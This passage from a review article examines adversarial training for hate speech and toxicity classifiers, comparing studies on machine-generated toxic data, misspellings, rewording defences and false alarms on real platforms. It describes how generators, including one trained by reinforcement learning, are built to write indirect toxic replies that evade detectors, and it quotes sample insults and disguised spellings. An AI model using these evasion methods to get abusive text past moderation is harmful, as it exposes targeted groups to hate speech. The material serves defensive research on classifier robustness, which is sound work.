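ALICE fooled HateBERT more often, but raters judged well over half of its supposedly toxic statements to be non-toxic. Across both kinds of prompt, the label taken from the prompt was wrong, or ambiguous to raters, for about a third of ALICE's statements and a fifth of the others.

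The paper's abstract states that human annotators labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech, but "toxic examples" here appears to mean only statements that the annotators had already rated as toxic. The figure comes from a separate check of 792 statements. Three people rated each statement, and all three agreed on 55% of them. These statements became a test set with human labels, while the training set kept the labels from the prompts.

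### What training on ToxiGen gained

Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned HateBERT and a RoBERTa toxicity classifier on ToxiGen, using ALICE's statements, an equal number of ordinary GPT-3 statements, or both sets together. They tested the classifiers on three human-written datasets: Social Bias Frames (social media posts), Latent Hatred, and Vidgen and colleagues' adversarial entries. The table shows the AUC.

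| Classifier and test set | Before | ALICE only | Ordinary only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| HateBERT, Latent Hatred | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| HateBERT, Vidgen and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa, Social Bias Frames | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, Latent Hatred | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa, Vidgen and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

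Training on both sets improved every score, so the machine-written statements helped the classifiers judge human writing. HateBERT gained the most. RoBERTa's score hardly rose on Vidgen and colleagues' entries, the only test set here that people had written to fool a classifier. At 0.54, it was still close to random.

Steering GPT-3 towards the classifier's mistakes made no overall difference on human-written text. The average AUC over the six rows is 0.61 with either ALICE's statements or ordinary ones. Using both was better, but this also doubled the training data. ALICE's wrong labels may have cancelled out the benefit of harder examples, but nobody tested this by correcting the labels and retraining the classifier.

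On the 792 machine-written test statements, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.96 for HateBERT and 0.93 for RoBERTa. A developer who looked only at these results would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

### A generator trained to evade detection

Newer systems train the generator itself to evade a detector. Kang, Lu and colleagues built one for Chinese in *Harder to Defend* (2026), starting from the language model Qwen3-8B. They first fine-tuned it on 12,242 examples to write toxic replies to an online discussion. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A reply gains 1 point if the detector, GPT-4o-mini, classifies it as safe and loses 1 point if it classifies it as toxic. A language model judge adds up to 1 point for keeping the harmful intent, being indirect, sounding natural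 and avoiding obvious toxic words.

Each part of the score has an adjustable weight. If the weights were equal, a harmless reply would earn 1 point just by passing the detector, and a skilful insult that got caught would earn 0. This is the same incentive to write harmless text as in ALICE, but here the model did not drift that way. On 1,361 test prompts, it produced 725 toxic replies before reinforcement learning and 1,055 after, with people checking the replies at each stage.

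Kang and colleagues' example of this kind of indirect insult translates as "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain." Finally, four smaller models disguise such replies with similar-sounding characters, swapped characters, traditional script or emoji.

The researchers tested seven detectors they had not used in training, and counted only texts that a separate judge confirmed as toxic. On average, the detectors missed 59.5% of the replies written before reinforcement learning, 68.4% of those written after it and 69.5% of the disguised versions. Indirect wording therefore caused many more misses than the disguises did. The same detectors missed 52% to 60% of the texts in five public datasets of Chinese toxic text. Moderation services from Tencent and Baidu missed over 90% of the disguised replies, while the language model DeepSeek-R1 missed 42%.

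Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B as a detector on these attacks and report that it became more robust. But all of its toxic training examples came from the generator, while the harmless ones came from public datasets, so a detector could do well on similar data by learning to recognise the generator's style. Toxic posts written by people and harmless replies written by the same generator would help test for this.

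### Hate speech from eight language models

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, took the opposite approach and aimed for variety without trying to fool a detector, so their method is data augmentation, not adversarial training. They collected 457,000 short descriptions of imaginary people. About 257,000 came from GPT-4o, which inferred each speaker's character from a hateful post on the message board 4chan, and the rest came from a general collection. They picked 2,285 descriptions that differed as much as possible, then asked eight language models to write what each character privately thinks about each of 34 groups, once positively and once negatively.

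The models produced 791,283 usable texts. Generating them took about $120 in fees and 40 hours of computing on graphics processors, not counting the labelling. Refusals were common among the commercial models. Claude 3 Haiku gave a usable answer to 12% of the prompts, compared with 99% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Two moderation tools and four general language models labelled the texts, and a text counted as hateful if at least four of the six labelled it hateful. In a sample of 400, these labels matched the majority of three human annotators 87% of the time. They matched on 276 of the 281 texts where the annotators all agreed, which leaves about 72 of the 119 texts, or 61%, where they didn't. Under this voting rule, a hateful text subtle enough that three of the six miss it enters the data as harmless, although adversarial training most needs correct labels for such texts.

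Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on a balanced set of 67,452 texts and tested them on three human-written datasets (HateXplain, the Davidson tweets and Measuring Hate Speech) and one machine-written dataset from *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Shen, Wu and colleagues had three people label 7,838 texts by six language models, and found that detectors did worse on text from newer versions of those models. Zhang and colleagues made the task easier by removing merely offensive posts from datasets that class them separately, such as the Davidson tweets.

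The paper averages F1 over all four datasets. The next table separates human from machine writing.

| Detector | Human-written, before → after | Machine-written, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds | 73.8 → 73.8 | 79.4 → 87.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on 13 hate speech datasets | 77.1 → 76.3 | 82.7 → 87.1 |
| Detoxify-BERT, trained on Jigsaw comments | 69.6 → 71.6 | 75.4 → 86.8 |
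| Detoxify-RoBERTa, trained on Jigsaw comments | 69.1 → 69.8 | 78.1 → 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model | 68.2 → 75.9 | 78.3 → 85.8 |

All five detectors improved on machine-written hate speech. On human-written text, the two detectors that had already trained on many human hate speech examples did not improve, while Llama-3.1-8B, which had no special training in hate speech, gained nearly 8 points. The generated texts seem to provide much of what an ordinary hate speech dataset would, and to add little for a detector that has already trained on one.

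RoBERTa trained only on the generated texts reached an average F1 of 70.4 on the three human-written test sets, compared with 73.8 when trained on Vidgen and colleagues' entries and the older datasets. That is quite close for data that no person wrote or labelled. But people did not write these test sets to evade a classifier, so the comparison does not test deliberate evasion, which is what human attackers are best at.

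Variety mattered here, as it did in the German project. With the training set fixed at 10,000 texts about five groups, using eight language models instead of one raised average F1 by 3.9 points.

Generated texts may be most useful when hate speech appears on a new topic and there are no human-written examples yet. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 labelled texts on six recent topics, including vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and tested detectors on an existing benchmark for those topics. Fine-tuning on the 540 texts raised overall F1 from 63.2 to 69.9 for the detector trained on Vidgen and colleagues' rounds, and from 61.1 to 72.7 for Cardiff-RoBERTa. They did not compare these gains with those from 540 human-written posts, which a small team of annotators could produce in a few days.

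## Does robustness extend to attacks the model was not trained on?

Developers can't collect every future attack, so adversarial training is much more useful if it also protects a classifier against attacks it wasn't trained on. In the best test so far, it protected against a new attack program when the program changed text in ways already covered in training. Protection seems much weaker against new kinds of changes and against human writers, although few studies have tested either properly.

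### Four ways for an attack to be new

Researchers call an attack "unseen" in very different situations. A developer might train a classifier on posts in which a program has swapped neighbouring letters, as in "Immigrants are usleess".

| What is new | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The examples | The same program swaps letters in other posts, such as "Refugees are wrothless" |
| The search method | Another program also swaps letters but chooses the words differently |
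| The kind of change | A program uses lookalike letters from another alphabet, or rewords the whole sentence |
| The author | A person writes a new insult, such as "Guess whose taxes will feed the next boatload" |

Attacks further down the table are usually, but not always, harder to handle. For example, a post in which someone mistypes "useless" is easier to catch than one that a program has entirely reworded.

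When Bespalov and colleagues tested ToxicTrap on a classifier trained on five similar programs, only the search method was really new.

### Why some misspellings prepare a model for others

The word fragments that a tokeniser produces help to explain where protection is likely to stop. The splits below are invented but typical.

| What someone types | What the model might receive |
|---|---|
| usleess (in the training data) | *us*, *lee*, *ss* |
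| usless | *us*, *less* |
| "useless" in lookalike foreign letters | single foreign letters, or the "unknown" token |
| good for nothing | *good*, *for*, *nothing* |

Training on "usleess" teaches the model to treat the fragments *us*, *lee*, *ss* as a sign of abuse when they follow "immigrants are". That helps a little with "usless", which begins with the same fragment and follows the same words. The model may also learn more generally that a run of odd fragments can stand for an ordinary word, and that the neighbouring words help identify it.

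The foreign letters share no fragments with the training examples, so only the neighbouring words can help the model. The phrase "good for nothing" contains no altered words, so training on altered words doesn't help. The model can learn that the phrase is an insult only from texts that contain it or something similar.

Robustness does not reliably carry over even from one kind of misspelling to another. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019) point out that swapping two letters changes the fragments a word is split into, and that this change is quite different from word to word, so the model may have no consistent pattern to learn.

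### Adversarial training or a model that repairs words?

Kurita and colleagues compared adversarial training with a model that learns to repair disguised words. Their attack targets words from a list of 50,000 that a simple classifier had linked to toxicity in the Civil Comments data, without using the target classifier. It disguises each listed word by scrambling the inner letters, inserting lookalike characters, or substituting a word with similar spelling. It also copies harmless phrases from the comment to the end.

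To check that the altered comments were still toxic, the researchers asked ten people to rate 200 comments, showing each person either the original or the altered version. The ratings did not differ significantly.

The repair model is a contextual denoising autoencoder. The researchers disguised 70% of the words in a large collection of web text and comments, then trained the model to predict the original words from the letters and the surrounding text. It needs the surrounding text because "duck" may be a bird or a disguised swear word. A separate classifier uses the repair model's internal vectors to judge whether a comment is toxic.

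The table shows the share of toxic Wikipedia comments each classifier caught. "Trained" means the classifier's training data contained the same kind of alteration.

| Alteration | BERT, not trained | BERT, trained | Repair model, not trained | Repair model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | – | 89.4% | – |
| Disguised words | 60.8% | 69.7% | 64.2% | 70.6% |
| Added phrases | 88.2% | 90.4% | 81.0% | 88.2% |
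| Both | 60.4% | 76.5% | 59.7% | 73.3% |

Adversarial training helped both classifiers, but the same program altered the training and test comments, so the test used only new examples of the same kinds of alteration. The gain in recall also overstates the improvement. For BERT with both alterations, recall rose by 16 points, but F1 rose only from 0.596 to 0.614. The published F1 scores imply that precision fell from about 59% to 51%.

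The repair model had been trained only on disguised words, so the added phrases were a new kind of change for it. On the Wikipedia comments, they reduced its recall by 8 points and BERT's by 3. On a test set of 860 tweets, they reduced the repair model's recall by 3 points and BERT's by 7. These results give no evidence that learning to repair words protects a classifier against other attacks.

Kurita and colleagues argue that the repair model should work better than adversarial training when attackers change which words they disguise, because it was trained on words of every kind, while adversarial training covers only the words on the developer's list. The argument is sensible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they used the same list for training and testing. They also didn't test an adversarially trained classifier on a kind of alteration missing from its training data.

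The two approaches work well together. Averaging the scores of the two trained classifiers raised recall with both alterations to 79.9% and F1 to 0.628.

### Misspellings that people invented

People who post abuse may alter words in ways that the designers of attack programs did not think of. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built a test set from misspellings that people had used on social media. They collected the misspellings with ANTHRO, an algorithm that *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le et al., 2022) introduced. ANTHRO groups words from social media by sound and spelling, so looking up "stupid" returns the variants people have typed. It sometimes groups unrelated words, such as "maim" and "mam".

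Ye and colleagues built the test set in four steps.

1. They cleaned the Civil Comments data and removed sentences that already contained non-standard words.
2. They used a BERT classifier to find the word that most affected each sentence's toxicity score.
3. They replaced that word with a misspelling from ANTHRO, which gave 2,120 altered sentences.
4. They asked five crowd workers to judge whether each misspelling could plausibly stand in for the original word. They threw out responses from workers who couldn't find the altered word, which left 1,707 sentences, and kept the 1,339 that the workers rated highly.

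The misspellings fall into five types: repeated letters ("stuppppid"), missing letters ("stupd"), special characters ("5tupid"), mixed capitals ("sTuPId") and capitals that spell a second word ("repubLIEcans"). Workers approved 89% of the last type but rejected more than 30% of those with missing letters or special characters, probably because these changes make the original word harder to recognise.

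Every comment in the set is toxic, so accuracy equals recall. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the misspelled ones. A RoBERTa classifier caught the most originals, 91.5%, but fewer misspelled comments than BERT, which caught 55.7% of them. Choosing the altered words with BERT may have put the BERT classifier at a disadvantage.

None of these results compares a classifier before and after training on machine-made misspellings. The closest evidence comes from four published attacks on Perspective, which Ye and colleagues retested in 2022. Writing "mo.ron" for "moron" had originally reduced a sentence's score from 0.80 to 0.13, but in the retest the altered sentence scored 0.86. The other three altered sentences also scored above 0.5. The researchers attribute these scores to defences that Perspective's developers had added.

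Perspective therefore handled these old machine-made examples but still missed many more comments when they contained human misspellings. This suggests the protection carried over only partly. But four sentences is a small sample, and the study doesn't show which altered texts, if any, Perspective had trained on.

Ye and colleagues did not train a classifier on the human misspellings, so their results don't show how much such training would help. They tested four spelling correctors, and the best one depended on the type of misspelling. Google's search suggestions restored 76% of the words overall but only 32% of those with special characters. Pyspellchecker, a simple word-by-word corrector, restored 81% of the special-character words but only 54% of those with repeated letters. Ignoring capitals deals with most mixed-case words but also removes the insult in "repubLIEcans".

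The test set covers only part of what human attackers do. People invented the misspellings, but a program placed them in the comments and left the rest of the text unchanged. Someone evading a filter could also change the wording, as Vidgen and colleagues' annotators did.

### Rewording a post before judging it

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* describes ARHOCD, a four-step detector that relies less on having been trained on an attack.

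1. The language model Llama rewords the post several times. Its instructions warn that the post may contain misspellings, swapped synonyms or rephrased sentences.
2. Five classifiers, all relatives of BERT or BERT itself, score the original post and every rewording.
3. A small neural network gives each score a weight. It starts from the assumption that a score deserves less weight if the classifiers disagree about that text, or if the classifier's scores vary a lot between rewordings.
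4. If the weighted average is above the threshold, the detector labels the post harmful.

For example, "Immigrants are usleess" might score 0.38. Llama might reword it as "Immigrants are good for nothing", which scores 0.90, and "Immigrants serve no purpose", which scores 0.80. The plain average of the three scores is 0.69, so the detector flags the post even though the misspelling fooled the classifier.

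For a single classifier and a plain average, *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* gives a lower limit on the chance of a correct answer:

$$P(\text{correct}) \ge 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

*N* is the number of rewordings, σ² is the variance of the classifier's scores for texts with the same meaning, and δ is the distance between their average score and the threshold. If σ is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, one rewording guarantees nothing, because the right-hand side is negative. Nine rewordings guarantee at least 77.5%.

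The formula depends on two assumptions that can easily fail. The average score must be on the correct side of the threshold, which it won't be if the classifier doesn't recognise the insult in any wording. The errors must also be independent, but if Llama misreads a disguised word, every rewording may contain the same mistake.

### How well did rewording work on hate speech?

The researchers used three attack programs in training. DeepWordBug changes characters, TFAdjusted is Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, and TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of a text. They held out a fourth program, ExplainDrive, which estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's answer and then changes the most important ones.

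ExplainDrive was tested on two hate speech datasets: ETHOS, a set of 998 online comments, and a larger set of posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Defence | ETHOS | Stormfront posts |
|---|---|---|
| None (BERT alone) | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary adversarial training of BERT | 63.6% | 65.1% |
| Llama cleans up the text once, then BERT judges it | 40.0% | 44.8% |
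| Several rewordings, judged by BERT | 34.1% | 41.3% |
| Several rewordings, judged by five classifiers | 24.8% | 29.9% |

Adversarial training lowered the attack success rate by about 5 points on each dataset, while a single clean-up by Llama lowered it by more than 25 points. The last two rows use a plain average, without ARHOCD's adversarial training or learned weights.

ExplainDrive's novelty can't fully explain why adversarial training did so badly. ExplainDrive swaps synonyms, among other changes, and the training data already included synonym swaps from TFAdjusted. Adversarial training also failed to protect BERT on ETHOS against TREPAT, one of the attacks used in training, which succeeded 51.4% of the time without adversarial training and 53.9% with it.

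The contrast with ToxicTrap may be partly due to how attack successes are counted. A classifier can resist ToxicTrap just by flagging more text. Here the success rate is the average of the rates for harmful and harmless posts, so flagging more text lowers the rate for harmful posts but raises it for harmless ones.

### Did the adversarial training itself carry over?

The full ARHOCD system did better than ordinary adversarial training against ExplainDrive, but it also has five classifiers and a language model. A second experiment better separates the effects of these parts. The researchers gave the competing methods five classifiers and a way to generate variants of each post, and also tested ARHOCD without its adversarial training. The table shows F1 under attack on ETHOS.

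| System | The three attacks used in training | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 72.6% | 68.3% |
| SAFER, which uses random synonym swaps instead of attacks | not tested | 73.8% |
| ARHOCD without adversarial training | 76.0% | 73.3% |
| ARHOCD | 78.3% | 74.7% |

ARHOCD kept most of its advantage over ordinary adversarial training even without its own adversarial training. That training lowered the success rate of the known attacks from 21.0% to 17.9%, but lowered ExplainDrive's only from 24.4% to 23.4%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. On a dataset of rumours, the benefit carried over fully to ExplainDrive, whose success rate fell by 3.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the known attacks. It isn't clear why the results differ between the two datasets.

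The ETHOS results are rough because the test set has only 100 comments, so each one is worth a percentage point. The published success rates for this second experiment may also contain a copying error, because the rates for ordinary adversarial training are identical to another method's on all three datasets, for both known and new attacks. The two methods' F1 scores differ, so F1 is probably the safer measure to compare.

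The main text of *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* doesn't make clear whether the researchers reran the attacks on each defended model. It assumes that attackers know how the detector works, which would suggest they did. But in the second experiment, the researchers tested every method on a single set of ExplainDrive texts, which sounds more like they reused the same attacks.

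### Comparing the studies

The next table lists the tests in this section and the most relevant earlier ones. "Not applicable" means that the attack program never uses the target model, so rerunning it would only produce more texts of the same kind.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | What was new | Result | Attack rerun on the retrained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues, BERT | Disguised words and added phrases | The same | Examples | Recall 60% → 77% | Not applicable |
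| Bespalov and colleagues, tweets | Five attack programs | ToxicTrap | Search method | Attack success 72% → 6% | Yes |
| *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, BERT on ETHOS | Three attack programs | ExplainDrive | Mainly the search method | Attack success 68% → 64% | Unclear |
| *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* | Thesaurus synonyms and random edits | Substitutions by BERT | Kind of change | Recall down 3 points | Not applicable |
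| Kurita and colleagues, repair model | Disguised words | Added phrases | Kind of change | Recall 81%, against 88% for BERT | Not applicable |
| Dinan and colleagues | Three rounds of single messages by people | Replies that depend on the conversation | Kind of attack | About 78% of replies fooled the model | Yes |
| Sinha and colleagues | TextFooler swaps, added to human attacks | Later human attacks | Author | AUC 0.78 → 0.77 and 0.77 → 0.76 | No |
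| Ye and colleagues, Perspective | Unknown | Human misspellings | Author | Recall 67%, against 81% on the originals | Not applicable |

Only Bespalov et al. and Dinan et al. clearly tested a retrained model against new attacks generated against it. The retrained model did well in the test where the attacks used familiar kinds of changes, but poorly in the test that used a new kind of attack.

### What can we conclude without a rerun?

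When nobody has rerun the attack on a retrained classifier, poor results are more reliable than good ones. If the classifier fails on texts written to fool some other model, an attacker who targets it directly should do at least as well, so the lack of any gain in Sinha and colleagues' experiment is informative. A good score on those texts is much weaker evidence of robustness, as Si and colleagues' film-review classifiers showed.

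Tests with random alterations understate the risk from people who try more than once. Kurita and colleagues' adversarially trained BERT missed 23.5% of toxic comments with both alterations. If writers tried three random versions of each comment, between 23.5% and 55% of toxic comments would get through in at least one version. The figure would be 23.5% if the classifier always missed the same comments, and 55% if every comment had an equal chance of being missed.

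## How do adversarially trained classifiers perform on ordinary posts?

Most posts are neither hateful nor written to fool a classifier, so a defence that causes slightly more false alarms can do more harm than good. Adversarial training can cause false alarms by making toxic text too common in the training data, attaching wrong labels to harmless text, or training the classifier on text that people rarely post. Experiments on other language tasks suggest that mixing adversarial examples with plenty of ordinary ones avoids much of the damage.

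### Too many toxic examples

Attack programs such as ToxicTrap alter only toxic posts, because nobody needs to disguise a harmless one. Suppose 80 of 1,000 training posts are toxic and a program adds five altered copies of each. The toxic share of the training set then rises from 8% to 34%, or 480 of 1,400 posts.

A classifier's scores depend partly on how common toxic posts were in training. In this example, the training data has six times as many toxic posts per harmless post as before. If the copies looked exactly like the originals, a borderline post's score would rise from 0.20 (odds of 1 to 4) to 0.60 (odds of 6 to 4), and a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. Real copies look different from the originals, so scores probably rise more for posts with odd spellings or unusual synonyms. Developers can reduce the problem by altering harmless posts at the same rate.

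The harm isn't inevitable. When Bespalov and colleagues retrained classifiers on ToxicTrap's copies, F1 on clean text did not fall.

### Labels that no longer fit

Mou and Lee (2024) warn in *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework* that changing an important word can reverse a text's correct label. For example, suppose a training set has 50 posts that mention immigrants, 40 of them hateful. A program copies each hateful post, replaces one word and keeps the "hateful" label, but in half of the copies the new word removes the insult. The training data now contains 30 harmless remarks about immigrants, 20 of them labeled hateful. A classifier trained on this data is more likely to flag harmless remarks about immigrants.

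Mou and Lee added a filter to remove poor-quality altered texts. They report that their classifier beat eight others by 5.5% on unaltered text and by up to 3.1% under attack. But they also designed a new network and a new loss function, so the 5.5% gain may not come from training on altered text. They also removed tweets that were offensive but not hateful from two of their datasets, and classifiers often mistake such tweets for hate speech.

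### Text that people rarely post

Human attackers concentrate on whatever the current model gets wrong, so their examples can differ a lot from ordinary text. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) measured this in a randomised experiment. Crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and some earned a bonus for each question that BERT answered wrongly. In a sample of 1,130 questions written without a model, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 in a sample of the same size that had fooled BERT. The researchers suspect that BERT was good at questions about dates and that the workers noticed.

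The messages that fooled Dinan and colleagues' classifier contained almost no profanity, so a classifier trained only on them would learn little about profane abuse, the most common kind. It would also learn little about ordinary harmless posts unless the developers added some to the training data.

### How rare hate speech affects precision

Vidgen and colleagues' final model correctly classified 95% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck and 93% of the harmless ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 posts, first using the share of hateful posts in their dataset and then a share closer to that of a real platform. This is only an illustration, because HateCheck is a test suite of short, clear sentences and the model's rates on platform posts may be quite different.

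| | 54% hateful | 1% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 5,400 | 100 |
| Hateful posts caught | 5,130 | 95 |
| Harmless posts | 4,600 | 9,900 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 322 | 693 |
| Precision | 94% | 12% |

The classifier makes the same proportion of mistakes in both columns, but on the second platform moderators would have to read about eight flagged posts to find one that is hateful. For half of the flagged posts there to be hateful, the classifier would have to leave more than 99% of harmless posts unflagged.

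Small changes in the false positive rate therefore matter a lot. If adversarial training raised recall from 85% to 95% and the false positive rate from 6% to 7%, it would look like a clear success on a balanced test set. But if 1% of posts were hateful, then for every 10,000 posts the classifier would catch 10 more hateful ones and wrongly flag 99 more harmless ones.

A developer can partly correct for this by adjusting the scores. If a classifier gives a post a score *s*, the probability *q* that the post is hateful on the platform follows from

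$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{platform}}/(1-\pi_{\text{platform}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

where π is the hateful share in each place. With 54% in training and 1% on the platform, a score of 0.90 means a probability of only 7%, and a post needs a score of about 0.991 before it is more likely hateful than not. Raising the threshold that far would also let more hate speech through. The formula assumes that the scores were accurate for the training data and that each class looks the same in both places. The second assumption is doubtful for adversarial data, so developers should set the threshold using a sample of real posts.

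### Detectors on a random day of tweets

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested public hate speech detectors on random samples of tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They took 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three people labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, and the share was below 2% in every sample.

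The metric is average precision, which is high if a detector ranks most hateful posts above harmless ones. The table compares the random tweets with existing academic datasets and HateCheck.

| Detector | Random tweets | Academic datasets | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over detectors, languages and countries | 9.4% | 40% | 87.2% |
| Perspective, English | 10.1% | 58.9% | 95.1% |
| Best open-source detector, German | 19.3% | 64.3% | 97.2% |

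Part of the gap comes from the measure, because a detector that ranked posts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of posts that are hateful. That share is about 69% in English HateCheck and about 0.7% in the tweets. The detectors did far better than chance on the tweets, but too poorly for automatic moderation. No threshold gave the best detector both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country.

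The mistakes Tonneau and colleagues found suggest where adversarial training might help, though they did not set out to test it. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Harmless tweets with high scores often quoted or mentioned hate speech, or were a few letters away from being hateful. Other high-scoring tweets were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the rest of the conversation.

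Vidgen and colleagues' annotators practised writing several of these kinds of harmless text, including quotations of hate speech that condemn it, swearing that doesn't attack a group, and insults aimed at one person ("you are a complete joke"). Training on such examples could plausibly reduce false alarms on ordinary posts, but the examples would have to outweigh the older datasets, where the "hateful" label often covers toxicity in general.

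The annotators' examples would not help with every target. Vidgen and colleagues' list of groups for annotators to focus on includes no political groups, which were among the most common targets in HateDay and accounted for up to 66% of the hateful tweets in German.

### Tests on datasets of real posts

Results on ordinary posts are mixed. Dinan and colleagues' classifier lost precision on Wikipedia comments, and augmentation made Furniturewala and Zubiaga's classifiers less accurate on unaltered Jigsaw comments. Vidgen and colleagues' successive models showed no large gain or loss on Reddit posts.

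In the *PersonaHate* tests on human-written text, Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on 13 datasets of ordinary posts, did slightly better than a RoBERTa classifier trained on Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds of adversarial data. The difference is probably weak evidence about adversarial data, because Cardiff-RoBERTa appears to be the detector released in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023), and its training data came from collections that include all three test datasets.

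Antypas and Camacho-Collados combined 13 datasets, none of which came from annotators trying to fool a model, so their results help show what variety adds without adversarial data. They trained TimeLMs, a version of RoBERTa with extra pretraining on tweets, and averaged its macro F1 over 12 test sets. It scored 61.0 when trained on the best single dataset, which had 1,147 tweets. It scored 64.0 when trained on a balanced sample of about the same size from all the datasets, and 70.7 when trained on all 58,213 training tweets. Adding adversarial entries to older data may therefore help partly because it adds another source, whether or not the entries fooled a model.

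In the same study, however, all five types of classifier did better on 171 new tweets, 20 of them hateful, after training on the small balanced sample than after training on the full, unbalanced data. RoBERTa scored 78.3 with the small sample and 56.2 with the full data. Raising the hateful share can therefore help when a classifier flags too little. But one person labelled these tweets, and with only 20 hateful ones, a few different answers would change the scores considerably. Hate speech was also over ten times as common in this test set as on most platforms.

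A classifier can also appear to perform poorly because datasets label posts differently. Vidgen and colleagues do not count an insult to one person as hate speech. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) uses their data together with two collections of social media posts, and counts every offensive post in one of those collections as hateful. A classifier that had learned Vidgen and colleagues' definition perfectly would be scored as wrong there for labelling personal insults as not hateful. The two collections also contain a far higher share of hate speech than a real platform does. The hateful shares are 29% and 54% in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), which uses the same collections.

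### One round of attacks on a question-answering model

Kaushik and colleagues ran a much cleaner comparison, though on a different task. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions with or without a model to fool, using the same 10,000 passages, and collected over 50,000 questions in each condition. They then built two training sets of about 11,300 questions, each with the same number of questions from each passage as the other.

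One adversarial set contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample of all the questions the same workers had written about those passages, including those that had not fooled BERT. The researchers also added each set to 23,100 existing questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that BERT answered in exactly the right words. The last two columns show averages of the published scores over three earlier adversarial test sets and over 12 other datasets, respectively.

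| Training questions | Original test set | Three adversarial sets | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 73.3 | 8.9 | 20.2 |
| New, written without a model | 48.6 | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| New, adversarial, all attempts | 46.4 | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| New, adversarial, successes only | 34.5 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Existing + written without a model | 72.1 | 19.1 | 35.4 |
| Existing + adversarial, all attempts | 72.5 | 23.8 | 33.6 |
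| Existing + adversarial, successes only | 72.2 | 22.7 | 29.3 |

Of the three new sets, the one containing only successful attacks gave the worst results on the 12 other datasets, though still better than the existing questions alone. Questions written without a model gave significantly better results than those attacks on nine of the 12 datasets, and by more than 10 points on six of them. Adversarial questions often helped on DROP, whose creators had used a model in the same way.

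Adding the existing questions kept performance on the original test set within about a point of its starting level and narrowed the gap on other datasets. When it included failed attempts, the adversarial mixture scored 1.8 points lower than the ordinary mixture on the 12 datasets and 4.7 points higher on the adversarial ones. That could be worthwhile for a classifier likely to face frequent attacks. RoBERTa's averages on the 12 datasets followed the same order, at 47.7 for the ordinary mixture, 47.0 with all adversarial attempts and 42.2 with only the successful ones.

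The failed attempts probably helped because they were closer to ordinary questions. Mislabelled examples may be another reason. A question with a wrong answer key will look as if it fooled the model, and validators checked only about 20% of the questions.

For hate speech, this suggests keeping the entries that the classifier got right. Vidgen and colleagues kept theirs, while Dinan and colleagues used only messages that had fooled the classifier, which may have contributed to their classifier's loss of precision. The best mixture for platform posts is still unknown. Vidgen and colleagues chose how many copies of each round to include by testing on their own annotators' entries, so the mixture they chose favours adversarial text.

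### Why did twenty rounds help?

Wallace and colleagues found that adversarial sentences were better training data than ordinary ones after 20 rounds. This seems to contradict Kaushik and colleagues, but they ran only one round, and ordinary sentences were also better in the first four rounds of the Wallace experiment.

By the end, the sentences written against a changing model were more varied and more complex, and they contained fewer accidental clues. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and so had to guess, was right 69.7% of the time on this data and 75.4% of the time on the ordinary data. Unusual examples may be hard to learn from unless there are enough of them to cover many different problems.

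The choice of test matters at least as much as the number of rounds. Wallace and colleagues found their gain on new sentences about the same ten passages that the workers had used. On two outside test sets, all the models did about equally well, including the starting model, which had not been trained on any of the new sentences. Most of Kaushik and colleagues' 12 datasets were also outside tests. Both experiments therefore fit the view that adversarial data helps with difficult examples from a familiar source but not reliably with text from elsewhere.

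The two experiments differ on whether training on adversarial data hurts performance on outside tests. Wallace and colleagues started with a RoBERTa model already trained on three large ordinary datasets, which may have protected it in the same way as mixing in existing questions. They also checked the labels more carefully, keeping a sentence only if all three checkers agreed or, after a disagreement, four out of five did.

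A hate speech project could apply this by having annotators adapt posts from the platform where the classifier will run, and by training on ordinary posts from that platform too.

### Group names, reclaimed slurs and dialect

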